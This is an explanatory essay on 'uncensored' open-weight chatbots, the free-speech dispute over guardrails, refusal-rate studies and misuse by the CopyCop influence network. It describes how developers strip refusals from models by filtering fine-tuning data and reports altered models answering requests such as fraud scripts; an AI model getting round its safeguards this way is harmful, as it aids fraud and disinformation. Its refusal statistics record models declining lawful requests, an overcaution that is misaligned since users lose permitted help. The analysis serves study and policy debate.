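# Stuart A. Thompson on "uncensored" open-source chatbots and the free-speech dispute over guardrails

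## What Thompson reported in 2023 and how the chatbots were made

An uncensored model is an artificial-intelligence model, free for anyone to download and run, that someone has altered to refuse far fewer requests than ChatGPT does. The makers of these models chose the word "uncensored", which critics dispute. In early July 2023, *The New York Times* published an article by its reporter Stuart A. Thompson about chatbots of this kind and the dispute over free speech they had started. He described them as lacking many of the guardrails that OpenAI, Google and other large companies had given their chatbots. A guardrail is any measure, whether trained into the model or added around it, that keeps a chatbot from giving certain answers. *The "threat" of unmoderated chatbots*, a commentary published by the American conservative website Hot Air, quotes the article's question of "whether chatbots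 should be moderated, and who should decide."

In the passage that Hot Air quotes, Thompson names GPT4All, FreedomGPT and WizardLM-Uncensored, which was made by the developer Eric Hartford. He reported that independent programmers or teams of volunteers had made many such chatbots for little or no money by repeating methods that AI researchers first described.

Five months before Thompson's July article, *Disinformation Researchers Raise Alarms About A.I. Chatbots* (Hsu and Thompson, 2023) covered warnings that ChatGPT would help to spread misinformation. A summary of that article by the news site AllSides (2023) leads with an experiment by NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online. NewsGuard's *Misinformation Monitor* (2023) reports that the experiment used 100 false narratives. ChatGPT had guardrails when NewsGuard tested it, while the July article was about chatbots with fewer.

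### How a chatbot learns to refuse

A company first trains what developers call a base model by having it repeatedly predict the next word in a very large body of text. Each prediction slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model and determine what it answers. The base model is good at continuing text but poor at conversation. After a question, it may produce an answer or several more questions, since web pages contain both.

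Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples to change a model's behavior, turns the model into a chatbot. For a chatbot, each example pairs a request with a suitable reply, and the training adjusts the model's weights to make similar replies more likely after similar requests. If the examples include refusals, in which the model declines a request, the model learns to refuse, much as it learns to be polite or to write in paragraphs.

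OpenAI had paid for human judgment at this stage. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure. People first write example answers for the chatbot to imitate, then rank several of its outputs from best to worst. A second model learns to predict those rankings, and the developers train the chatbot to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. This takes many hours of skilled work, which few outsiders could afford.

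By the spring of 2023, outsiders had a strong base model. Meta had licensed LLaMA for research only, but its weights leaked online shortly before OpenAI released GPT-4 on March 14. The leak made LLaMA in practice an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, run and change. The press often calls such models open-source. Outsiders still needed a set of examples to train it on, and the cheapest way to get them was to generate them with OpenAI's models. Researchers at Stanford fine-tuned LLaMA on 52,000 examples that an OpenAI model had generated and called the result Alpaca. Another project, Vicuna, used 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had posted to a sharing website.

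WizardLM is an example of how ChatGPT's refusals could enter another model's training data. In *WizardLM*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023) set out to build a model that could follow complicated instructions. They took Alpaca's requests and had ChatGPT rewrite them in four rounds, for instance by adding a constraint or a further step of reasoning each time. ChatGPT also wrote the answers. This produced 250,000 pairs of requests and answers, and the team fine-tuned a version of LLaMA with seven billion weights on 70,000 of them. None of the paper's stated aims concerns refusing requests, but ChatGPT declined some of them, and its refusals could be included in the data as the correct answers.

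Xu and colleagues had a filter that caught some of these. It discarded any reply of fewer than 80 words that contained the word "sorry", on the theory that such a reply usually meant the rewritten request had become too hard. Refusals worded differently got through. Hartford reprints one in *Uncensored Models*, the blog post explaining his project. The request is a puzzle in which the reader is a spy who must hide the message "meet me tonight" in the last letters of a list of quotations about success, without any AI system noticing. ChatGPT declines to help with "illegal or unethical activities, including espionage", without using the word "sorry". A model trained on that pair learns something about when to refuse and how to phrase it, but this is a poor example to learn from because the word game is harmless.

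So a refusal from one of these early open models usually reflected OpenAI's policy rather than one its own developers had drawn up. The smaller model learned that policy indirectly, from examples, and its generalizations from them made the copy even less exact. Hartford compares this to a big brother teaching a little one.

### WizardLM-Uncensored and the problem of bias

Hartford, a former Microsoft engineer, made WizardLM-Uncensored by training the model again on the same collection of examples after removing refusals and answers that he counted as biased. He had several reasons, of which the one that Thompson quoted was the computer owner's right to control what runs on the machine. He also had a design in mind, which he calls composable alignment: users should add the values they choose to a model that comes with none built in. (Alignment, in his usage, is the shaping of a model's answers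 to fit a set of values.)

Hartford changed the model's weights, so every copy of the modified model includes the change. A jailbreak, by contrast, is a prompt that gets a forbidden answer from a model without changing its weights. It has to work anew in each conversation, and the company that runs the chatbot can block it. Hartford also did not have to teach the model anything new to get the extra answers. "The information is already in the base model," he told the technology news site 404 Media for its article *Andreessen Horowitz Funds ‘Uncensored’ AI*. Fine-tuning had determined which parts of that information the chatbot would give out.

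Refusals are fairly easy to recognize because they come in stock phrases, and two people who read the same reply will nearly always agree on whether it declines the request. Bias is harder to recognize. Hartford's post describes ChatGPT as aligned with American popular culture and American law, "with a liberal and progressive political bias", and he set out to remove as many biased answers as he could along with the refusals. QuixiAI's *WizardLM 13B Uncensored*, the description of one version of the model, describes the replies targeted for removal as those that contained "alignment / moralizing".

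Someone has to decide which replies those are. If an answer about heavy drinking ends with a warning about liver disease, one reader will call the warning medical information and another will call it a lecture. An answer on immigration that gives the humanitarian case before the economic one may look slanted to some people and ordinary to others. There is no neutral test, and the model is trained on whichever answers are kept. A commenter on Hartford's post asked Hartford how he could know that an answer was biased, and whether he would simply be giving the model his own bias in another direction.

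The objection is sound, though it does less damage to Hartford's larger scheme than it may appear to. It doesn't challenge the claim that a model can be made to refuse less, but it does undermine the idea of a starting point with no values. Even if every refusal were removed, the training data would still contain tens of thousands of replies in which ChatGPT did answer, with its usual tone and its usual choice of what to mention first. The base model would also still be shaped by what people had written on the internet. Hartford calls the base that composable alignment needs "unaligned", but his method can only produce a model that refuses less.

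### GPT4All, FreedomGPT and Open Assistant

GPT4All came from Nomic AI, a company that makes software for exploring large datasets. *GPT4All*, a preliminary report by Anand, Nussbaum and colleagues, describes about four days of work. The team collected roughly a million answers from GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model then behind ChatGPT, cut them to 437,605, and fine-tuned LLaMA on those. Computing cost $800 and OpenAI's fees were $500. The team also supplied a compressed version small enough for an ordinary computer. The programmer Simon Willison, in *gpt4all*, called it the easiest way at the time to run a chatbot derived from LLaMA at home.

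The company's later history of the project, also titled *GPT4All* (Anand, Nussbaum and colleagues, 2023), lists ChatGPT's refusals among the frustrations that prompted the project. GPT-4 had refused a wide variety of questions with the phrase "As an AI Language Model, I cannot...". The paper also reports that when the team cleaned the data, it removed examples in which GPT-3.5 had refused to answer, treating them as defects along with garbled and very short replies. Nomic AI thus did much of what Hartford did, but gave data quality as its reason and did not describe the work as uncensoring.

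In their history of GPT4All, Anand and colleagues concede that unfiltered models like it could help malicious users produce dangerous material, such as instructions for biological weapons. They argue that leaving the technology with a few secretive research groups is also dangerous, and conclude that the benefits significantly outweigh the risk. But they do not estimate the marginal risk, which is the harm a model adds beyond what people could already do with search engines, other models or their own effort, so their conclusion is a statement of preference.

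Nomic AI soon shifted GPT4All from training chatbots to an application that runs other people's, because larger organizations were releasing open models of their own. By August 2023 the application supported more than 35 models, including Hartford's, and had over 50,000 monthly users, counting only those who had agreed to share data. In a rough comparison on seven standard reasoning tests, the seven-billion-weight WizardLM averaged 61.7 and Hartford's uncensored version averaged 59.8. With only one pair of models and a gap of two points, it is hard to conclude more than that removing the refusals did not make the model noticeably better or much worse at reasoning.

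Age of AI, a venture-capital firm in Austin, Texas, released FreedomGPT, apparently in the last days of March 2023. TechBriefly (2023) described it on March 31 as less than a week old. Age of AI's launch announcement, *Now There's an AI GPT Chatbot Without Censorship*, promises a program that runs privately on the user's own computer and will "answer any question without bias". Its technical claim is much narrower, that FreedomGPT "does not add censorship after the fact".

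The gap between those two promises comes from the underlying model. According to Age of AI's *FAQs*, FreedomGPT ran on Stanford's Alpaca, which was trained to converse on text generated by an OpenAI model. Hartford lists Alpaca among the models that already have some alignment built in. The firm's answer to complaints about offensive output refers to the model's "natural tendency to avoid saying such things", which users had to work around. Reporters had little trouble doing so. Tangermann's *Deranged New AI Has No Guardrails Whatsoever, Proudly Praises Hitler* relays the results BuzzFeed News got, including the praise for Hitler. But the firm's own description is of a chatbot with no filter added, which is a weaker claim than the "100% uncensored" at the top of the same page.

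Age of AI later added a web version, an app store for other developers' models and its own model, Liberty, which FreedomGPT advertised as answering every question. FreedomGPT claimed in a white paper that its web host had dropped it without explanation and that Meta had stopped people from mentioning its address in private messages. By 2025 it was selling subscriptions to more than 50 models, including ChatGPT and Claude. *Network Traffic Analysis of Freedom GPT* (2025), a study by the network-testing equipment maker Keysight, recorded a session in which the choice of model was left on automatic and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro replied. A customer who wanted a chatbot without guardrails could therefore end up using a big company's model.

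Open Assistant began from the same discontent with closed chatbots, but its team took nearly the opposite approach and asked volunteers to write the training examples. According to heise online's *OpenAssistant*, the project's leading figures were the developer Andreas Köpf and the YouTube personality Yannic Kilcher, who worked with LAION, a German association that publishes open data for AI. More than 13,500 people took part, playing both the user and the assistant, and the first release contained 161,443 messages in 35 languages. The team fine-tuned several base models, including LLaMA, on these messages.

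Open Assistant's organizers forbade text from ChatGPT. Moderators banned contributors who pasted it in, and the organizers searched for telltale phrases such as "as a large language model". Open Assistant therefore inherited few of OpenAI's refusals, though Kilcher and colleagues admit that some ChatGPT text probably got through. The project had its own written rules, which anyone could read. Contributors writing as the assistant could not break the law of Germany, Britain, the United States or their own country. They also could not encourage violence, or give information useful for self-harm to someone who plausibly intended it. Otherwise, they were not supposed to dodge questions. On dangerous subjects they were supposed to explain the danger and answer, an approach that Kilcher and colleagues compare to informed consent in medicine. If a user asked for an opinion, the assistant was supposed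 to give at least two common viewpoints and present none as its own.

That last rule is one way to handle the difficulty Hartford ran into, but it does not remove it, because volunteers still chose which viewpoints counted as common and which of several replies was best. In a survey of contributors, 89.1 percent identified as male and the median age was 26. These figures are rough because only 270 people answered, all reached through the project's chat channel. Kilcher and colleagues warn that the data probably reflects the contributors' values, especially those of a few very active members.

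Enforcing the rules also took labor. Kilcher announced the end of the Open Assistant project in a video on October 24, 2023. He counted it as a success that other teams were already training on the data. Willison notes in *OpenAssistant is Completed* that running the servers and the moderation teams had become a bigger burden than the organizers could justify. A closing notice from Open Assistant points to a second and final collection of conversations.

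### How others took up the article

Hot Air reads Thompson's article as a story about the rights of machines. It asks whether guardrails violate a chatbot's freedom of speech and answers, sensibly, that a program that cannot take offense has no more claim to that freedom than Amazon's voice assistant Alexa. But the lines it quotes from the *Times* are about who may decide what a chatbot says, not whether chatbots have rights, and the person they quote, Hartford, is complaining as an owner. Hot Air also describes developers as "hijacking the underlying code" of ChatGPT and Google's Bard. None of the projects above had access to that code. They used Meta's weights or another open base model, and in most cases a large amount of text written by OpenAI's models. Hot Air makes a stronger point when it asks whether users should now be responsible for checking dubious answers.

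The First Amendment Coalition, an American free-speech organization, published a short notice of the article that focuses more on the people involved. The organization mentions the fear that the new chatbots will worsen the spread of child sexual abuse material, hatred and lies, says their developers have no interest in restraining themselves, and asks what can be done, given the place of free speech in the United States. It thus assumes that the developers were the ones deciding, at least for the moment, which answers Thompson's second question.

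Some of them also found backers. Andreessen Horowitz, one of the largest venture-capital firms in Silicon Valley, included Hartford in a group of open-source developers it supported with grants. 404 Media reported that the firm took no stake and wanted no financial return. Hartford said that the firm paid for the computing behind a later model, Dolphin, had no control over the work, and asked only to decide whether he would thank it by name. The firm did not disclose the sums. 404 Media found the sponsorship troubling because of what the models would say, but acknowledged that outsiders cannot properly measure or correct the bias in OpenAI's system because they cannot examine it. The money has since moved from grants to commerce. Wright (2026) reported in *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* that by September 2026 a start-up was offering an open-weight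 model with many of its safeguards removed.

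## The free-speech arguments over chatbot guardrails

Hartford objects to guardrails on models that people run for themselves, but not to those on ChatGPT. He calls it "unarguably a good thing" for popular chatbots on public websites to resist dangerous and controversial questions, and he thinks OpenAI's choices are pretty good for general purposes. He adds that guardrails give a company political and legal cover.

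### Hartford's reasons and the replies to them

In *GPT-4's rebuttal to Uncensored Models*, Hartford had OpenAI's model argue against his post and then for it. He explained that his human opponents had mostly offered "shrill demagoguery", and declared his own side the winner. Some of GPT-4's replies are good, but others miss the best objection.

Hartford's most quoted argument is that he owns his computer, so a model running on it should answer him without arguing, just as a toaster toasts when its owner wants. GPT-4's response was that AI, unlike a toaster, can have far-reaching effects on society. That is true of AI in general, but it doesn't explain whom a private conversation on one machine would harm. A better reply is that Hartford also published the altered weights, which affects people who never download them. His ownership argument supports a right to change a model at home but doesn't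 by itself justify publishing it.

Hartford also writes that every group, including Democrats, Republicans, Christians and Muslims, deserves its own model, because American popular culture is not the only culture and no single alignment is correct. GPT-4 generated the objection that a group might be extremist, and then a reply on Hartford's side that left that problem to the police. But a model built for a religious community might well refuse more requests than ChatGPT does, for example about blasphemy or sex. The argument therefore supports letting different people choose different guardrails, and does not particularly support having none.

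Hartford's argument from lawful uses is stronger. He complains that many models refuse to help novelists write characters who murder or torture. He also defends erotic role-play, which is legal, and curiosity, since wanting to know how a bomb works is very different from building one. Mark Gimein made a broader version of the complaint in *The Atlantic* in November 2023, arguing that a chatbot that cannot say anything controversial is not worth much. Security firms and the police also have uses for uncensored models, such as studying attacks to stop them.

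Defenders of guardrails reply that a company can make them less clumsy without abandoning them, and several have. That works well for fiction, because a murder in a novel doesn't need working instructions. It works less well for curiosity, because a curious person and a bomber may type the same question. Any rule will therefore either refuse some innocent people or help some dangerous ones.

Composable alignment needs a base model with no values built in. Even if Hartford's filtering could produce one, nobody has to add values afterwards, and the model works without them. A public website that ran the model would have a reason to add guardrails, by Hartford's own account, but a person at home might not.

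Finally, he holds users responsible for what they do with the output, as they are for what they do with a knife, a car or a lighter. Text that GPT-4 generated on his behalf adds that society makes rules for drivers and punishes those who break them. But those rules include licenses and number plates, which apply before anyone has an accident, and a model running offline has no equivalent. Its developer cannot see who is using it or for what. Users remain responsible for their crimes either way, but a chatbot, unlike a knife, can also encourage a crime. Samuel Hunter, who directs academic research at NCITE, an American counterterrorism research center, finds the way some altered models encourage a user's violent plans more worrying than the information they give.

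### Weidmann on power

Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR report from May 2026, quotes Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a program that removes refusals from open-weight models. He shares Hartford's view that AI models are tools, but his main concern is power. He says that a "very small set of entities", meaning the big AI companies, decides what is acceptable and that this creates "a stifling intellectual climate". He also fears that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, they will lock in their position forever.

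*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), an essay published by the machine-learning teaching group fast.ai, had made a similar argument about AI in general. It warns that rules made in the name of safety could leave the strongest AI to groups that can afford to train it or are willing to steal it.

Both arguments have some force, but removing refusals does less to reduce unequal power than Weidmann suggests. A person who removes them from a free model still has only that model, while a leading company can use a better one internally with whatever guardrails it likes. The International AI Safety Report, an expert review commissioned by the British government, estimated that open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones, according to Michigan Public. That gap comes from differences in money, computing power and expertise, but a ban on altered models would widen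 it, and Weidmann's argument is most persuasive against such a ban.

### Three things that people call censorship

In this dispute, "censorship" can mean a company limiting its own product, a government ordering the company to limit it, or a government banning people from having altered models. Hartford's complaint about OpenAI's politics concerns the first, and Weidmann's fear about the powerful mostly concerns the third.

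The First Amendment to the United States Constitution protects free speech from governments, so OpenAI does not violate it by training ChatGPT to decline a request. Users may still have a moral complaint. Brown (2026), in *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence*, reviews the work of philosophers who think that the largest social media platforms owe their users some freedom of expression because they control so much public attention. The complaint is weaker against a chatbot, because someone whose request is declined can still write and publish the post without its help, whereas a platform that hides a post cuts its author off from an audience. It is also weaker as long as people can download a model that refuses less.

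Government orders, which need not be laws, are a different matter. Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, found that Chinese models had substantially higher refusal rates than models from elsewhere, and they treat state censorship as a distinct source of bias. In the United States, officials have mostly relied on pressure. Mchangama, who runs the think tank The Future of Free Speech, describes a Senate hearing at which Republican senator Marsha Blackburn complained that Google's open-weight model Gemma had generated false and defamatory stories about her. She told a Google executive to "shut it down", and the next day the company disabled consumer access to the model. Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* reports that Missouri's attorney general suggested chatbots' answers about the president might break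 state law.

It can be hard to tell a company's choice from a government's influence. Slashdot's *New Free Speech Concern* relays a July 2026 Associated Press report on a study in which Meta's Oversight Board tested ten commercial models. The models were more than twice as likely to refuse to write critical material when its target was a restrictive government or its leader. Claude, made by the American company Anthropic, declined to produce a pamphlet against China's leader. This could have happened without a request from Beijing, because a model trained on text written under a government's censorship can reflect that government's preferences.

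A ban on altered models would go further than either, because it would apply to people at home as well as companies. Whether the American Constitution would allow such a ban depends partly on whose speech a chatbot's answer is.

### Whose speech is it?

Legal scholars disagree about whose speech, if anyone's, a chatbot's output is. Madeline Lamo and Ryan Calo treat it as the programmers' speech, and Cass Sunstein treats it as the user's. Toni Massaro and Helen Norton wrote in 2016 that existing law did not rule out rights for a sufficiently complex machine. Peter Salib, a law professor who advises the Center for AI Safety, reviews and rejects all these positions.

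Salib argues in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) that nobody with First Amendment rights is communicating when a chatbot answers. A video-game designer can build a story into the game, but chatbot developers want their product to be able to say almost anything, including things they have never considered or would reject. They also cannot predict its answer to a new question. Salib compares them to parents, who do not speak through their children. The user is not the speaker either, because people ask a chatbot for something they have not already thought of. The machine has no constitutional rights, and a company has only those that derive from the people in it.

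Salib still sees limits on what governments may do, because the First Amendment also protects listening and the tools that people use to speak, though less strictly. If a law restricts what people may hear from a speaker who has no rights, Salib would ask whether the government has a "legitimate" and "bona fide" interest. A law restricting tools for speech would have to pass intermediate scrutiny, which is harder to satisfy than that test but easier than strict scrutiny. Strict scrutiny requires a law to be the least restrictive way to serve a compelling interest.

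Corbin Barthold, an internet policy lawyer at the American think tank TechFreedom, wants courts to apply strict scrutiny to most rules about what chatbots may say. His argument in *AI + 1A* (Barthold, 2026) begins with the listener's rights. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office for communist propaganda before it would deliver any. Barthold reasons that if people have a right to read that propaganda, they also have a right to read a chatbot's answer, whoever or whatever produced it.

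This is Barthold's better argument, because it does not depend on finding a speaker. But not all the precedents favor the listener so strongly. The phrase "legitimate and bona fide" comes from *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), in which the Court let the government keep out a Belgian Marxist whom American academics wanted to hear in person. Barthold calls that case "a wash". The two lawyers are also thinking of different chatbot answers: Salib of instructions for a pandemic virus or an attack on a power grid, Barthold mostly of political opinions, medical advice and companionship. Many people would want a strict test for one set and a lenient test for the other, which neither lawyer's general rule quite provides.

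Barthold also argues that companies have a right of editorial control. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a majority of the Supreme Court reasoned that a social media platform expresses itself by choosing which posts to remove and how to rank the rest. Barthold concedes that the decision did not strictly depend on this reasoning, since the Court returned the cases to the lower courts on another ground. An AI company makes similar choices when it selects training data and sets guardrails. When Google's image generator produced Black Nazis and Asian Vikings in early 2024, people blamed Google, and the company changed the generator.

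The same right would protect a company that chose to have no guardrails. Barthold relies on *Hurley* (1995), in which the Court allowed the organizers of a St. Patrick's Day parade to exclude a gay group. In Barthold's reading, the organizers would have been equally protected if they had let everyone march. A state could not then easily order Hartford to put refusals back into his models or order OpenAI to remove them from its own. Since the right is a defense against the government, it would give Hartford no claim against OpenAI.

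If Salib is right instead, both orders become easier to defend. There would also be more room for a law against political bias in chatbots, which people who dislike guardrails might welcome at first, but the officials who enforced it would face Hartford's problem of deciding what counts as bias. Salib's theory also fits refusals less well than ordinary answers. OpenAI cannot foresee most of what ChatGPT will write, but it did decide in advance that ChatGPT should decline certain requests, so a refusal is probably the output closest to being the company's own speech.

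### The Character.AI ruling

In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida considered whether the First Amendment protects chatbot output. A mother had sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, after her teenage son took his own life following conversations with one of them. The company asked the court to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds, arguing among other things that the public has a right to receive information from AI whether or not anyone is speaking.

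Judge Anne Conway refused, writing that the company had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech" (an LLM, or large language model, is the kind of system behind a chatbot). She drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's separate opinion in *Moody*, in which Barrett asked whether a person makes an expressive choice when a company leaves a decision to an AI system. Barthold objects that Barrett was only raising questions. He argues that no court could say how much human choice would be enough, and gives the example of Jackson Pollock, who did not know where every drop of paint would land.

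The ruling let the case go forward, but the parties later settled, so Conway's reasoning remains one trial judge's early view that no higher court reviewed. By March 2026, legislators in several states had proposed much broader rules. A bill in Minnesota would exclude AI from the state constitution's protection of speech, though it could not affect the federal First Amendment. One in New York would stop chatbots from giving substantive advice in medicine, law and other licensed professions. These proposals and the lawsuit push companies toward more guardrails, the opposite of what Hartford wants.

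*Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) may be the most useful precedent for altered models. The Supreme Court held that a state has no business telling a man alone in his own house what he may read or watch, even when the material is obscene. Barthold thinks the same should apply to talking to a chatbot at home, which is close to Hartford's argument about his computer. But the Court later declined to extend the precedent to child sexual abuse material, and Stanley had been prosecuted for possessing films, not distributing them. A law against publishing altered weights would therefore be easier to defend than one against keeping them. Under Salib's approach, a court might treat the model as a tool for speech and require less justification for either law.

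### How often chatbots refuse lawful requests

The practical importance of the arguments about guardrails depends on what the guardrails block. Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi (2025) of The Future of Free Speech, based at Vanderbilt University, gave eight leading models the same 64 requests between August 26 and September 10, 2025. All the requests were lawful and concerned disputed subjects, such as transgender athletes in women's sport, reparations for slavery, and whether Covid-19 leaked from a laboratory.

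In 24 of the requests, the researchers asked for the arguments people make for a position. In the other 40, they asked for a Facebook post promoting one. They counted an answer as a refusal if the model declined or contradicted the request, but not if it complied and added counterarguments. The table gives the share of requests that each model accepted.

| Model | Arguments (24) | Facebook posts (40) | All (64) |
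|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | 100% | 93% | 95% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 (Mistral AI) | 100% | 93% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 100% | 85% | 91% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 100% | 68% | 80% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (DeepSeek) | 79% | 80% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 100% | 58% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B (Alibaba) | 75% | 40% | 53% |

The six models from American and French companies would all explain any of the positions. When they refused, it was to write social media posts advocating one, which a company might reasonably see as a different service. GPT-5 and DeepSeek refused equally often, but GPT-5 refused only to write posts, whereas DeepSeek also refused to explain some arguments, all on subjects sensitive in China, such as Taiwan and the Tiananmen massacre. A single refusal rate can therefore reflect both a company's caution and a government's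 demands. Publishing a model's weights did not make it more willing to answer either, since Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen are all open-weight and Qwen refused most often.

Refusals had become less common. In a smaller test in February 2024, Anthropic's model had accepted 36 percent of requests, Google's 46 percent and OpenAI's 71 percent. The later test's larger set of requests may explain part of the change, but Anthropic's model had refused every Facebook post in 2024, and its successor wrote more than half of them. Hartford's complaint was therefore more justified in 2023 than it would have been two years later.

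The study has other limits. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues agreed on the topics among themselves, wrote only in English, and sent each request once, although a model may answer the same question differently each time. They used the developer interface rather than the public websites, but a check with 12 of the requests found no significant difference between the two. They also left out anything illegal, so the results cannot show whether the guardrails stop dangerous requests.

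### The reasons companies give

In February 2023, a few months before Hartford made his case, OpenAI published guidelines under which ChatGPT was to avoid controversy on "tricky topics" or give facts instead of opinions (Fortune, 2023). OpenAI now says that it trains its models to follow its principles, its policies and "human values", and that it tries to reduce harmful or biased output. It does not say there whose values it means, which was Hartford's question.

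The other companies' rules leave similar gaps. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues compared the published terms of all eight companies with international human rights law. That law does not bind companies, but it requires any limit on speech to be clear, serve a stated and legitimate purpose, and go no further than necessary. Seven of the companies had rules on hate speech and disinformation, but none fully explained the purpose of those rules. Anthropic and Mistral mention protecting elections, and Google and Mistral mention health, but these reasons cover only some of what they prohibit. Google tells users not to engage in "sexually explicit, violent, hateful, or harmful activities" and allows exceptions where the public benefit outweighs the harm. DeepSeek forbids content that is "hateful", "offensive" or "vulgar". Mistral is the most specific about whom it protects, with a fixed list that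 includes race, religion, disability and caste.

xAI has no such rules. It warns that its chatbot may produce coarse or violent language if users ask for it, and tells them to respect the guardrails and not to mislead people. Among the large companies, that comes closest to Hartford's view that the user is responsible.

Some companies have also begun to explain why they want fewer refusals. Meta reported that Llama 4 declined fewer than 2 percent of questions on debated political and social topics, down from 7 percent for an earlier version. OpenAI described training ChatGPT to give as much of an answer as is safe instead of declining outright. Both companies thus accept part of Hartford's case, that refusing a harmless request has a downside. But such statements don't reliably predict how a model will behave. Mistral's model accepted far more of the requests than Anthropic's did, even though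 Anthropic has publicly committed itself to free expression and the researchers found no such commitment from Mistral.

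## What uncensored models answer and how they have been misused

Companies have loosened their guardrails, but the case for keeping any depends on what people do with chatbots that lack them. In 2023, much of the worry was about misinformation.

### The warnings of 2023

A few days before Thompson's article, the scientist and author Gary Marcus and NewsGuard's co-chief executive, Gordon Crovitz, published the opinion piece *Would you be able to recognize AI misinformation?* (2023) in the Washington Examiner. They expected chatbots to spread falsehoods "at an unprecedented scale", partly by accident. Chatbots build text from likely next words, so it is fluent and confident whether or not it is true. ChatGPT had already invented a sexual harassment accusation against a law professor and cited a nonexistent newspaper article as the source.

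Marcus and Crovitz expected deliberate misinformation to come largely through fake news sites. Partisans were already secretly funding more than 1,000 websites that posed as independent American journalism, and over 270 supposed news sites made with AI had appeared. Because a chatbot can write large amounts of text for such sites, the two could easily imagine hundreds more in swing states before the 2024 election. Some might send Republicans to the wrong polling place or tell Democrats to vote on Wednesday. Advertising would help pay for the sites, because software places many online ads without anyone checking where they appear.

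Marcus and Crovitz's main evidence was that the latest version of ChatGPT, despite its guardrails, had produced all 100 false narratives that NewsGuard's analysts requested, including an article claiming that the government had staged the Sandy Hook school shooting. Their warning therefore applied to chatbots in general, and the guardrails of the time did little to prevent such misinformation. They wanted AI companies to train their models to detect misinformation, with help from NewsGuard's own catalog of false claims. That training could improve ChatGPT, but it would not affect a model that someone had altered and was running at home.

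### A test of 20 altered models

In *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), Bahrad Sokhansanj, an engineer at Drexel University who also practices law, measured how much more altered models will answer than original ones. Sokhansanj gave 50 unsafe requests to 20 altered models and five originals. DeepSeek's R1 model drafted the requests and Sokhansanj edited them, avoiding well-known safety tests because the makers of altered models might have trained on those. Nearly all were plain requests with no attempt at a jailbreak.

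On average, the altered models answered 80.0 percent of the requests, or about 40, while the originals answered 19.2 percent, or about 10. These figures include partial answers but not nonsense or errors. OpenAI's GPT-5 judged the answers, and in a sample of 300, its judgments of whether the model had complied matched Sokhansanj's own 99.7 percent of the time.

Model size made no consistent difference. A model with about 14 billion weights ranked sixth, above several much larger ones, so people do not need a data center to run a model that seldom refuses. The kind of request mattered more. For requests for harmful instructions, such as a script for defrauding elderly people, the share answered rose from almost nothing to more than 75 percent. It rose least for requests that invited racial or sexual bias, and Sokhansanj suggests that the people who alter models may care less about those.

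Some of the 50 requests are unsafe only under Chinese rules, such as those for a poem praising Tibetan independence or a post questioning the Communist Party's role in the Cultural Revolution. Such a poem or post is lawful speech in most democracies, so the 80 percent figure is not the share of dangerous requests that altered models answer. The altered models based on DeepSeek answered 74 percent of the requests about Chinese rules and 80 percent of those about European ones, but only 50 percent of the general requests, on subjects such as drugs, phishing and Holocaust denial.

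The comparison group was also small. One of the five originals, a DeepSeek model, answered 39 percent of the requests, while the other four averaged about 14 percent. The 20 altered models came from a collection of 8,608, and the selection favored larger and newer ones. These figures are from the original October 2025 article. Sokhansanj (2026) published a two-page correction in the same journal, *Future Internet*, in January.

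This test recorded only whether a model complied. Even a perfect version would not measure harm, because it would not show whether the instructions work or whether the user could have found them elsewhere. To estimate marginal risk, a researcher would have to count only what the altered model adds, such as a higher chance of success, savings in time or money, or more people able to try. The added risk is probably small for a drug recipe that has been online for years, even if the answer looks alarming, but it could be large for a task that previously took rare skill.

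### CopyCop and the spread of false stories

A common reply to the misinformation warnings is that falsehoods do their damage when people spread them, not when a machine writes them. The Russian influence network CopyCop, which probably uses an uncensored model, is a good test of this claim. *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025), a report by Recorded Future, a company that tracks online threats, counts more than 300 fake websites that the network set up that year, most posing as local news outlets in countries such as the United States, France and Germany. The company judges that John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, very likely runs the sites with support from Russian military intelligence.

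The evidence that CopyCop uses an uncensored model is fairly good. At a Moscow roundtable in January 2025, Dougan complained about the Western bias of existing models and mentioned an uncensored version of Meta's Llama. Some of the sites had also mistakenly published a chatbot's remarks to its operator, including a note at the end of one article that "this rewrite aims to provide a clear and concise summary".

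Recorded Future came closer to guessing which version the network uses. It looked for a Llama release that roughly matched the knowledge cutoff date in the chatbot's replies, then picked the two most popular uncensored versions. In its summary, Recorded Future says that both are likely in use, but in its detailed discussion it says only that one of them potentially is. One of the two belongs to Dolphin, the series Hartford started. Anyone can download the weights, so the network could be using that model without his knowledge.

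CopyCop uses the chatbot mostly to rewrite articles from real news organizations, which fill the fake sites so that they look like working newspapers. But Recorded Future thinks that a Moscow think tank, and sometimes Dougan himself, prepared most of the stories meant to do damage. One such story, based on a forged letter, accused Ukraine's president of paying journalists to attack Donald Trump. Sympathetic influencers then spread these stories on social media.

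Of 35 sites aimed at Americans, only six had carried CopyCop's own false stories or been mentioned on social media. The other 29 had published rewritten news that apparently almost nobody noticed. This mostly supports the reply to the warnings, because publishing machine-written text was not enough to attract an audience. People were involved in both creating and circulating the stories that spread.

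But what a chatbot writes can also help a false story spread. The story looks more believable on a site full of ordinary news, and a chatbot supplies that news cheaply in languages the operators may not speak. CopyCop added Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili in 2025. The 29 quiet sites have not necessarily failed, since the network tends to leave a site idle until it has a story to place there. Unread articles can also end up in search results and in the training data of other chatbots, which Dougan has described as a goal.

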